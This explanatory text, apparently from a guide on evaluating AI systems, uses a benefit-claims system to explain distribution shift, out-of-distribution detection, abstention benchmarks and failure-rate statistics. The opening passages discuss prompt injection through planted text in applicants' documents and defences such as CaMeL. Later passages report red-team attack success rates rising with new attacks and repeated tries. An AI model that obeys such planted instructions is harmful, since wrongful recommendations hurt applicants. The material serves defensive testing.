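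CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, applies this idea to agents more strictly. One model plans the steps from the user's request and has no access to the untrusted documents. Another model extracts information from the documents but can't use any tools. Text in a document therefore can't add a step to the plan, although it can still corrupt the extracted information.

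Testers can check such limits without finding a successful injection. They assume the attacker already controls the model, replace its output with the most harmful commands they can think of, and see which ones the surrounding software carries out. The result doesn't depend on anyone's skill at writing hostile text, so a new attack on the model can't invalidate it.

Limits on permissions can't prevent harm that an agent can do through its ordinary job. The benefit system must be able to recommend a grant, which is what the author of the landlord's letter wants. The caseworker's review helps only if the caseworker reads the payslips as well as the recommendation. The authority still needs to know how often such planted text changes the recommendation and how often a caseworker notices.

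## How are systems tested on inputs unlike their training data?

Testers need to know how accurate a system is on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, and whether it can recognise such inputs and pass them to a person. To measure accuracy, they test the system on labelled cases from a population that the developers did not train on, which gives an estimate of $R_{\text{shift}}$. To measure recognition, they mix unusual cases with ordinary ones and count how many of each the system flags.

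### How a population can change

Let $x$ stand for the documents in an application and $y$ for the correct decision. A population of applications has a joint distribution $P(x,y)$, which factors as $P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$ or $P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$. Researchers classify shifts by which of these factors changes.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes, but the correct answer for any given input does not. Suppose a new town joins the benefit scheme, and many of its residents are self-employed and send tax statements instead of payslips. A caseworker would apply the same rules, but the system was trained on few tax statements.

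In a label shift, the mix of correct answers $P(y)$ changes, but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same. For example, a system might wrongly refuse 2 per cent of applicants who qualify and wrongly approve 8 per cent of those who don't. If half of all applicants qualify, its error rate is 5 per cent. If a recession raises that share to 80 per cent, the error rate falls to $0.8\times2+0.2\times8=3.2$ per cent, but the system wrongly refuses 16 of every 1,000 applicants instead of 10.

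In a concept shift, $P(y\mid x)$ changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. This happens when the authority raises the income limit. The new form with a box for yearly income causes both a covariate shift and a concept shift, because the page looks different and the same figure in the box now means something else.

Developers can prepare a system for tax statements by adding some to its training data, but data collected before a rule changes can't show the new rule. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) notes that under concept shift the old data may give little insight into the new population, and that most research has dealt with covariate shift. The benefit system makes its recommendation from a table of extracted facts, and distribution shift in tabular data had received little attention when *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular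 Data with TableShift* (2023) appeared.

### Building a shifted test set

Testers usually record the source of each case and keep all cases from some sources out of training, so they can test the system on them. If they instead split an authority's archive at random, files from every office would probably end up in both the training and test sets, and the test would not measure how the system performs on files from an unfamiliar office.

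*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) collects ten datasets, nine of them split in this way. One holds out a hospital, and another holds out some of the cameras used to photograph wild animals. A third, made up of satellite images, holds out later years, with training images from 2002 to 2013 and test images from 2016 to 2018. The authority could hold out an office, a year, a make of scanner or all letters in one language.

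To test how well a system works for different groups of people, testers often keep every group in the training data, though some may be rare, and report the score for the worst-scoring group instead of the average. Koh and colleagues do this in the tenth dataset, using online comments that mention different demographic groups. When they compare accuracy across thousands of product reviewers, they report it for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, because the lowest score might be due to chance.

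Developers also need a separate shifted set for choosing a model's settings, because otherwise they would tune the model to the test data. With ten offices, the authority might use seven for training, one for tuning and two for the final test.

A low score on the held-out office may come from harder cases rather than from the shift. Koh and colleagues describe a program that finds heads of wheat in photographs, trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the test fields, the heads are harder to find there, even for a program trained on those fields. To separate the two causes, testers can train another model on a mixture that includes the new population. Suppose the benefit system is 95 per cent accurate at its old offices and 88 per cent at a new one, and a version trained partly on the new office's files reaches 91 per cent there. Then unfamiliarity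 explains about three of the seven lost points, and the other four are probably lost because the new office's cases are harder. This comparison needs many labelled files from the new office, so testers often have to settle for the simple difference between the old and new offices' scores.

### How much accuracy is lost

A model's accuracy can drop a lot on inputs that differ from its training data too subtly for people to notice. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and hired workers on the same platform to check the labels. Models were about 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the resulting 10,000 pictures, now called ImageNetV2, than on the original test set. The best model's accuracy fell from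 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and AlexNet's from 56.5 to 44.0.

The drop in accuracy on the new pictures was too large to be chance, since the margin of error was about one point. The latest models gained more on the new pictures than on the old ones, about 1.1 points for each extra point on the old test. This counts against the suspicion that the drop came from researchers spending a decade tuning their models to the old pictures, because the latest models had undergone the most tuning and should then have gained the least on the new pictures. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the old test.

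ObjectNet, published by Andrei Barbu and colleagues in 2019, deliberately shows household objects in unusual positions and settings. It contains 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). Models did about 40 to 45 per cent worse on it than on ImageNet. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises how this figure was obtained, because the original study gave whole cluttered scenes to models designed to name a single object. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) points out that a substantial drop remains after allowing for problems with the labels.

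The WILDS datasets go beyond everyday photographs. The table shows results for six of the ten datasets, as percentages. The wildlife figures are F1 scores, which account for both missed animals and false detections, and here give rare and common species equal weight. The other figures are accuracies.

| Task | What differs in the test | Ordinary score | Shifted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming animals in photographs | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
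| Finding tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Detecting toxic comments | Worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Predicting stars from reviews | New reviewers, 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Completing program code | New code collections | 75.4 | 67.9 |

Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with large drops and left out others where a realistic shift made little difference, including one on recognising objects from cars in different places, so these figures do not show how often shift causes harm. They also found that training methods designed to cope with shift mostly did no better than ordinary training. On the tissue slides, ordinary training reached 70.3 per cent and the three special methods between 59.5 and 68.4. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*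 (2026) recounts that DomainBed, an earlier comparison of 14 such methods, found that their reported gains came largely from inconsistent testing. A supplier's statement that it used a "shift-robust" training method is therefore weak evidence that a system can cope with shift, unless the system has been tested.

### Accuracy on the line

Accuracy fell on ImageNetV2, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern elsewhere, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary test data. They rescaled both axes with $\Phi^{-1}$, so that a change from 98 to 99 per cent counts for more than one from 50 to 51, and the points then often lay close to a straight line. The line explained 99.6 per cent of the variation on ImageNetV2 and 98.4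 per cent on the satellite images. Old and new kinds of model fell on the same line, and training for longer or on more data mostly moved a model along it.

This pattern gives testers a baseline for robustness. If $\beta(a)$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy $a$, Taori and colleagues define the model's effective robustness as

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big).$$

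For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues fitted the line $\beta(a)=1.11a-20.2$, which predicts a model's ImageNetV2 accuracy from its ImageNet accuracy $a$, both in per cent. Suppose a developer replaces a model that scored 78 per cent on ImageNet and 66.4 on ImageNetV2 with one that scores 82 and 71. The ImageNetV2 score has risen by 4.6 points, but almost entirely because the new model is better at ordinary pictures. The line predicts 70.8 for any model with 82 per cent on ImageNet, so the new model's effective robustness is only 0.2 points.

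Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models on natural shifts and measured their effective robustness, which is accuracy beyond what a model's score on the standard test set would predict. Most techniques meant to improve robustness gave none. The exception was training on larger and more varied data, which gave the most accurate models only about one or two percentage points on the new ImageNet-style test sets. One model trained on 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness. A model's robustness to computer-generated damage was at most a weak guide to its robustness to natural shifts.

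A model can also have high effective robustness because its accuracy on ordinary data is low. In a test on nearby video frames, adversarially trained models scored 6.7 points above the line on average. But those based on ResNet-50 were 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than ResNet-50s without this training. Testers should therefore report accuracy on the shifted data alongside $\rho$.

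The line can help estimate accuracy even when nobody has labelled the new cases. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement follows nearly the same line. Suppose the authority has several models, and pairs that agree on 94 per cent of the old town's files agree on 85 per cent of the new town's. A model with 94 per cent accuracy in the old town then probably has about 85 per cent in the new one. This estimate could be badly wrong under a concept shift, because two models might both read a yearly income of 15,600 euros as a monthly one and agree on a wrongful refusal.

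### Where the line breaks

On the tissue slides, accuracy at the training hospitals is a poor predictor of accuracy at a new one. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95 per cent accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent at the new hospital. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

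A model that outperforms another on ordinary data sometimes does worse than it after the shift. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), Teney, Lin and colleagues reported this for the tissue slides and for four of five other datasets. It can happen when a model relies on a spurious feature, one that is associated with the right answer only in the training population. Suppose caseworkers at the old offices stamped files once they were complete, and most complete files ended in a grant. Relying on the stamp makes a model more accurate at those offices, but less accurate at a new office that stamps every file on arrival.

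Earlier studies could easily miss these cases. Teney and colleagues followed a single network through training and saw its accuracy at the new hospital fall as its accuracy at the old hospitals rose. The trend disappeared when they plotted networks that had different starting points but the same amount of training. Developers who stop training when ordinary accuracy is highest may pass over the version that would do best in a new place.

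An average over the whole new population can also hide such a reversal. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell whether chest X-rays showed a medical finding, and tested them on 71,433 images from another hospital system. Across all these images, the models' accuracy correlated strongly (0.86) with their accuracy on images like those they were trained on. A search program then found 55,000 of the new images on which the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models that did better on the familiar images tended to do worse on these. In other datasets, the largest subset with a clear negative correlation made up 6 to 50 per cent of the images or texts.

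Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one set of models and measured the correlation with another, because a program that searches for a negative correlation could find one by chance. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was close to zero in the images that most models got wrong, so the program had not simply collected hard cases. It is less clear what the selected X-rays have in common. One group of lung-lining conditions appeared in 68 per cent of them, compared with 61 per cent of all the X-rays, but that difference is too small to explain the reversal by itself.

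MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 per cent of new data. But a negative correlation means only that models with better average performance tended to do worse on those cases, not that the best model necessarily did worst.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the line is common partly because most benchmarks lack the kind of shift that makes models less accurate when they rely on spurious features. Reversals may therefore be more common in use than in published tests. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also cause reversals. The authority should check the new office's results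 by type of document and type of applicant before it relies on the average.

### What is new to a model trained on much of the web?

Anyone can look up what ImageNet classifiers were trained on, but the makers of large language models seldom publish their training data, so a tester can't be sure that any public text is new to the model. Image researchers had the same problem when they started from networks that others had already trained. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of domain generalization ignores this earlier training, which may have included the kind of picture that the test treats as unseen.

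Models trained on broad data can still meet unfamiliar inputs, because the web contains few examples of some specialised material, such as an authority's internal forms. CLIP, for example, is a model trained on captioned pictures from the web. Methods based on it failed to pick out unusual items in *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of industrial images, even in a simple task with almonds. Large models can also rely on spurious features. The best model that handles both images and text scored 37.9 per cent on questions designed around such features in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025).

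Since testers can't hold out a part of the web, they look for material that the model is unlikely to have seen. Their main worry is contamination, where test questions or their answers are in the training data. The model may then recall answers it could not have worked out, which makes its score too high. One check is to keep some questions private and compare scores on the public and private sets. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, did this in October 2026 with AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. Across 86 models, scores were on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so there was no sign that publication had helped the models in general. One or two models could still be contaminated without noticeably changing the average.

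Another check is to test a model on events from after its training data ends, or at least on very recent ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 per cent. The flaws were public, so the model might have read about them. OpenAI therefore built a second version using flaws from June to August 2026, and again reported a substantially higher score for Astra. This supports the claim of progress, but comparing different models doesn't measure contamination. Measuring it would require comparing the same model's scores on old and new flaws of equal difficulty.

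For the benefit system, the most important recent events are rule changes. If the income limit rises in July and the model's training data ends in March, testers can run the same applications with and without the text of the new rule. If the model fails only without the text, the authority has to supply the current rules with every case. Failing even with the text is more serious, because it suggests that the model is applying the limit it learned in training instead of the one in the prompt.

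Newly written problems test whether a model can do more than recall its training data. In 2025, Ivo Petrov and colleagues gave language models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad soon after the problems' release, and had experts grade the proofs. Almost all the models scored below 5 per cent, although some did very well on contests that required only a final number. By July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Results on new problems go out of date quickly, and the problems soon stop being a test of unseen material because their solutions appear on the web.

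Models see low-resource languages in training, but only rarely, because little text exists in them. MMLU-ProX, a 2025 benchmark by Weihao Xuan and colleagues, translated the same exam questions into 13 languages. The best models at the time answered over 70 per cent correctly in English, but only around 40 per cent in languages such as Swahili. Newer models may have narrowed this gap. The authority could measure the gap by having translators put 200 archived letters into each language its applicants use. It should also add letters originally written in those languages, because a translated English letter lacks the expressions and local documents that a real applicant would include.

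### Can the system recognise an unusual input?

A system that can't handle a new form may still be safe if it passes the form to a caseworker. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each input a score $S(x)$ for how unusual it looks and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$. The simplest detectors treat a low top probability from the classifier as a warning. Others measure how far the network's internal representation of the input is from those of the training examples.

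Testers often summarise a detector's performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unusual input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Suppose three normal applications score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two unusual ones score 0.5 and 0.9. The unusual application scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one unusual and one normal application, so the AUROC is 83 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

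The AUROC covers all possible thresholds, but the authority has to pick one. Another measure, FPR@95, gives the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95 per cent of the unusual inputs. Detectors with similar AUROCs can have very different false-alarm rates at that threshold. In one comparison in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the detectors OpenMax and ODIN had AUROCs of 86.9 and 82.2 per cent, but their false-alarm rates were 48 and 77 per cent.

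*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods under the same conditions. It separated near outliers, which resemble the normal pictures or are hard to detect, from far outliers, which are easier to detect. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10's ten kinds of object, a photograph of an apple is a near outlier and a handwritten digit is a far one. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for three methods that work with an already trained classifier.

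| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability (MSP) | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Distance to training examples (KNN) | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| Trimmed internal signals (ASH) | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

No method was best on every dataset. ASH was the best of the three on ImageNet and by far the worst on CIFAR-10. Far outliers have since become easy to detect in some tests, and *Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 99.56 per cent on them with a multimodal language model. But an authority should expect mostly near outliers, because few people applying for a benefit submit something unrelated to their application.

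A detector must also ignore unusual inputs that the system can handle. A slightly blurred payslip differs from the training data, but if the system still reads it correctly, an alarm only wastes a caseworker's time. When the OpenOOD researchers counted damaged and restyled pictures of familiar objects as normal, all the methods had serious difficulty. A detector that receives only the inputs cannot detect pure concept shifts. If the income limit rises, for example, the payslips look the same as before, so the detector raises no alarm.

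### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 per cent of applications are unusual, and the authority's detector catches 95 per cent of them with a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. Out of 10,000 applications, 100 are unusual, and the detector flags 95 of those. It also flags 20 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 1,980. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{95}{95+1{,}980}\approx 4.6\text{ per cent},$$

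or about one in twenty. If a caseworker needs ten minutes to check an alarm, the authority spends about 346 hours to find 95 unusual applications.

The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how common unusual applications are. In the month when the authority introduces a new form, unusual applications might make up 10 per cent of the post, and about 35 per cent of alarms would then be right. If only 1 per cent of applications are unusual, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1 per cent for half of all alarms to be right. The AUROC and FPR@95 do not depend on the proportion of unusual applications, so the authority has to estimate it from its own post before it can plan the work.

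### Are detectors tuned to the benchmark's outliers?

A common objection is that a detector may do well on a benchmark because its designers tuned it to the kinds of outlier the benchmark contains, when nobody can list in advance every input it will meet in use. Zhang and colleagues point out that many earlier studies chose a detector's settings using the same outliers they later tested it on. Rankings of detectors can also change with the choice of data. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) concludes that rankings of zero-shot detectors, which work from the names of the classes without task-specific training, do not transfer from one setting to another.

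OpenOOD tunes each detector on outliers from categories that don't appear in the test. This prevents tuning on the test outliers themselves, but researchers still see the published test results and can keep designs that happen to do well on that test. Another way to limit the problem is to use a method with less to tune. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a large pretrained network without class labels or further training.

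Benchmarks can also give the detector accidental clues. If the normal pictures come from one collection and the outliers from another, a detector may respond to differences in lighting or file format instead of content. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by taking its outliers from ImageNet itself. An earlier project had rechecked all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set and could not assign 2,597 of them to any ImageNet class. Annotators examined each of these and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside those classes. One showed a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, but was labelled "electric ray".

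On these pictures, no combination of classifier and detector had an FPR@95 below 51 per cent. Rozumnyi and colleagues define FPR@95 differently from OpenOOD. They set the threshold so that 95 per cent of normal pictures pass, then measure the share of outliers that also pass. In the authority's case, the detector would hold up only 5 per cent of normal applications but would miss at least half of the unusual ones. These pictures are probably harder than most outliers a system will receive, since they had already misled people once, but the results show that a good score on easier benchmarks can't be relied on for close lookalikes.

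The authority can apply the same lesson to its own test by withholding some kinds of unusual application from the people who tune the detector. They might tune it with foreign payslips and outdated forms, while the testers use handwritten letters and applications meant for another office. If the detector catches 95 per cent of the foreign payslips but only 60 per cent of the handwritten letters, the lower figure is the better guide to how well it will catch unusual applications that nobody anticipated.

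### Testing whether a language model declines to answer

A language model can also abstain when it meets an unfamiliar case, by saying that it doesn't know or by asking for help. Testers measure abstention with questions that the model should not answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets of such questions and tested 20 models on them. Some questions have no known answer, some leave out necessary information, some rest on a false premise, and others depend on facts that have become outdated.

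Kirichenko and colleagues found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Further training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention 24 per cent worse on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects developers train such models on most. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found signs inside reasoning models that distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems, although the models often failed to say that a problem had no solution. Models may therefore fail to abstain partly because their replies leave out information they hold internally.

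More recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test that originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model does not answer correctly. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, gives 200 wrong answers and declines the other 200, its rate is 50 per cent. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

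A year later, the rates differed widely among the leading models. In late October 2026 Artificial Analysis reported 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. In November it reported 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A strong model therefore does not necessarily decline questions it cannot answer correctly.

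The hallucination rate is misleading without the accuracy. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can get a rate this low by declining nearly every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few. A model that answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other 10 per cent has a rate of 100 per cent, even though only one in ten of its answers is wrong.

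AA-Omniscience measures whether a model guesses when it lacks the facts to answer. It doesn't test how the model handles inputs unlike its training data, because even a question about an obscure fact can resemble thousands of training questions. A model that answers "I don't know" when asked about an obscure law might still read a yearly income as a monthly one on an unfamiliar application form, without flagging any uncertainty, even if every fact on the form is simple.

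For the benefit system, the testers would therefore run their own abstention test with, say, 200 applications on the new form and 200 on the old one. For each form, they would count correct recommendations, wrong recommendations and cases referred to a caseworker. Suppose the system gets 120 of the new forms right, refers 50 and gets 30 wrong, but refers only 4 of the old forms. It does respond to the change, but it still gives a wrong recommendation on 15 per cent of the new forms without alerting a caseworker. If the testers add a note to the model's instructions that the income box is now for yearly income, and the errors fall from 30 to 5, the authority has found a simple remedy for this form. It will need to repeat the test when the form changes again.

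## How many tests are enough, and what does a failure rate mean?

A test that finds no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose testers run 300 applications through the benefit system to see whether it ever uses a page from another applicant's file, and it never does. If the system makes this mistake with probability $p$ on each application, the chance of a clean run of $n$ applications is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, testers reject values of $p$ that would make a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. The limit is where

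$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the limit is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 300 clean passes, the testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. This means that a system with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would pass all 300 tests at most one time in twenty. An authority with 100,000 applications a year might still have nearly 1,000 mix-ups. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 clean passes.

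A single failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, so the testers would have to plan for about 475 applications to claim "below 1 per cent" with one failure. If the developers instead repair the fault, they need to test 300 new applications. A clean result on the same 300 would be weak evidence, because they used one of those applications to make the repair.

The rule assumes that the test cases are independent random draws from the inputs the system will receive. Three hundred applications from one office in August may not meet that condition, and attacks certainly don't, because attackers choose and adapt their texts. If 300 attack texts from an old collection all fail, the rule gives an upper limit on the success rate of other texts from that collection, but not of newly written attacks. US red-teamers used new attacks to raise the success rate against one agent from 11 to 81 per cent.

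### The rate on the test and the rate beyond it

The blur test of the benefit system used 2,000 archived applications. At the strongest blur, the system wrongly refused 24 of them, or 1.2 per cent. The limit was 1.5 per cent, so it passed on that sample. But the authority wants to know about next year's applications, and another 2,000 might have produced 18 wrongful refusals or 33. For the wider population, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 1.7 per cent, which is above the limit. They would need roughly 4,500 applications with the same observed rate to bring that upper bound below 1.5 per cent. The EU AI Act requires "probabilistic thresholds" for tests of high-risk systems, and whoever sets one should say whether it applies to the failure rate in the test sample or in the wider population.

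NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the agency's February 2026 publication on statistical models for AI evaluation, calls the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual margin of error, based on the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$, is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Running each question several times makes the estimate of generalized accuracy more precise. A statistical model that also estimates how hard each question is can narrow the margin further, but relies on more assumptions.

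### One try or a hundred

Suppose a planted instruction has a 1 per cent chance of working each time the system reads it. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 works is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63 per cent. Suppose instead that the system always obeys the instruction in the same 1 per cent of applications and never in the others. After 100 tries in each application, the instruction has still worked in only 1 per cent of applications. Running each application once would give a failure rate of 1 per cent in both cases.

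The difference also matters to honest applicants. If errors occur at random, a family that the system wrongly refuses will probably get the right answer when it applies again, but if the same application always produces the same error, the family will be wrongly refused every time.

Testers can tell the two apart by running each case several times and keeping the results for each case separate. The table shows what they would expect from 1,000 applications with ten runs each. Both columns have 100 failures in 10,000 runs.

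| Applications with | Independent failures | Same cases always fail |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 904 | 990 |
| One to nine failures | 96 | 0 |
| Ten failures | 0 | 10 |

Real systems usually fall somewhere between. When the US AI Safety Institute repeated each attack on its test agent 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attack had had an independent 57 per cent chance on each try, the rate would have reached almost 100 per cent, so some attacks must have had little or no chance on any try. NIST's statistical models also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of AI models averaged about 83 per cent both on word problems about tables of penguins and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent on each penguin question than on each logic question, but their scores varied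 more across the penguin questions.

The average success rate for a single try can even stay the same while the success rate over many tries changes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent 100 harmful requests to two older Llama 2 models and varied the temperature, a setting for how randomly a model picks its words. The success rate for one try stayed at around 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

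### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 recent models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 families of four questions, each made up of an original and three variants with different names, wording or layout but the same logic. Every model answered every question six times.

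From these six runs, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four of them, picked at random, are all correct. If $c$ of the six are correct, this chance is $\binom{c}{4}/\binom{6}{4}$. One wrong answer in six reduces it to 5/15, or a third. Multiplying the chances for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct. The table shows the averages for four of the models, in per cent.

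| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points on all 16. Astra's first three figures are almost equal, so nearly all its errors are on questions it gets wrong every time, and asking again would hardly help. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often gets a question right on one run and wrong on another. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall in the last column comes from questions the model never answered correctly in six runs, and half from questions it answered correctly in only some of them.

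For the same number of errors, the score in the last column is higher when the errors are concentrated on a few questions than when they are scattered. Gemini 4 Carbon gets all 16 answers right 80.5 per cent of the time, whereas it would do so $0.956^{16}$, or 49 per cent, of the time if its answers were independent.

Failures can be concentrated in a single variant of a question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three variants together produced 11 in 324 runs. A tester who had written only one of those three would have found almost no errors.

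Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, so these rates don't estimate how often the models fail at everyday tasks. Refusals and cut-off answers also count as failures. Counting them as correct would raise Claude Opus 5.5's figure in the last column from 63.0 to 67.4 per cent. Individual people answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly, but nobody measured how often a person gets all 16 right.

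The benefit authority needs both rates. Most applications go through the system once, so the single-try rate predicts how many recommendations will be wrong. The rate across variants is closer to a test of equal treatment, since two families with the same income and rent should get the same recommendation even if their letters put the facts in a different order.

### Similar tests count for less

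Suppose the 300 clean passes at the start came from ten applications, each in 30 slightly different versions. If all versions of an application always pass or fail together, the testers have in effect run only ten tests. The 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is then 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

Usually the results within such a cluster are only partly alike. If each cluster has $m$ cases and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same cluster, $n$ cases carry about as much information as

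$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For the twelve best models in Humanity's First Exam, $\rho$ was between 0.09 and 0.20. With four questions to a family, the 544 questions are worth roughly 340 to 430 independent ones.

Large clusters can reduce the effective sample size much more, even when the correlation is weak. If the authority takes 100 applications from each of 20 offices and $\rho$ is 0.05, its 2,000 applications provide about as much information as 340 independent ones. Taking ten applications from each of 200 offices would raise that number to about 1,380. Sampling more offices therefore helps more than collecting more applications from each.

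Kelly and colleagues allow for clusters when they calculate their margins of error. They draw 136 families at random from the 136 in the test, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculate the score. They repeat this many times, and the spread of the scores gives the margin. Drawing whole families avoids counting four related questions as four separate pieces of evidence.

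### Correcting for an imperfect judge

When a language model decides which replies count as failures, its own mistakes become part of the failure rate. Suppose the authority sends 10,000 hostile messages to a chatbot, and a judge model rates 5 per cent of the replies as harmful. People have checked a sample of the judge's verdicts. Its sensitivity, the share of harmful replies that it flags, is 90 per cent. Its specificity, the share of harmless replies that it lets pass, is 97 per cent. If $t$ is the true rate,

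$$0.05=0.90\,t+0.03\,(1-t),\quad\text{so}\quad t=\frac{0.05-0.03}{0.90-0.03}\approx 2.3\text{ per cent}.$$

About 230 replies are harmful, and the judge flags 207 of them. It also flags 293 of the 9,770 harmless ones, so most of the 500 flagged replies are false alarms.

With failures this rare, the estimate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the specificity were 96 per cent, the true failure rate would be 1.2 per cent, and if it were 98 per cent, the true rate would be 3.4 per cent. To estimate the specificity to within one percentage point, people would have to check about 1,100 harmless replies. If the judge flags a smaller share of replies than its estimated false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number. Either the false-alarm rate was overestimated or the true failure rate is too low for this judge to measure.

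A judge can also make one system look worse than another that is equally safe. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both produce harmful replies half the time. The judge classifies 80 per cent of each system's replies correctly, but it misses more harmful replies from the first and raises more false alarms about the second, so the measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent. Earlier researchers saw this kind of problem in practice when their judges often mistook one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models. Testers therefore need to check the judge separately on each system they compare.

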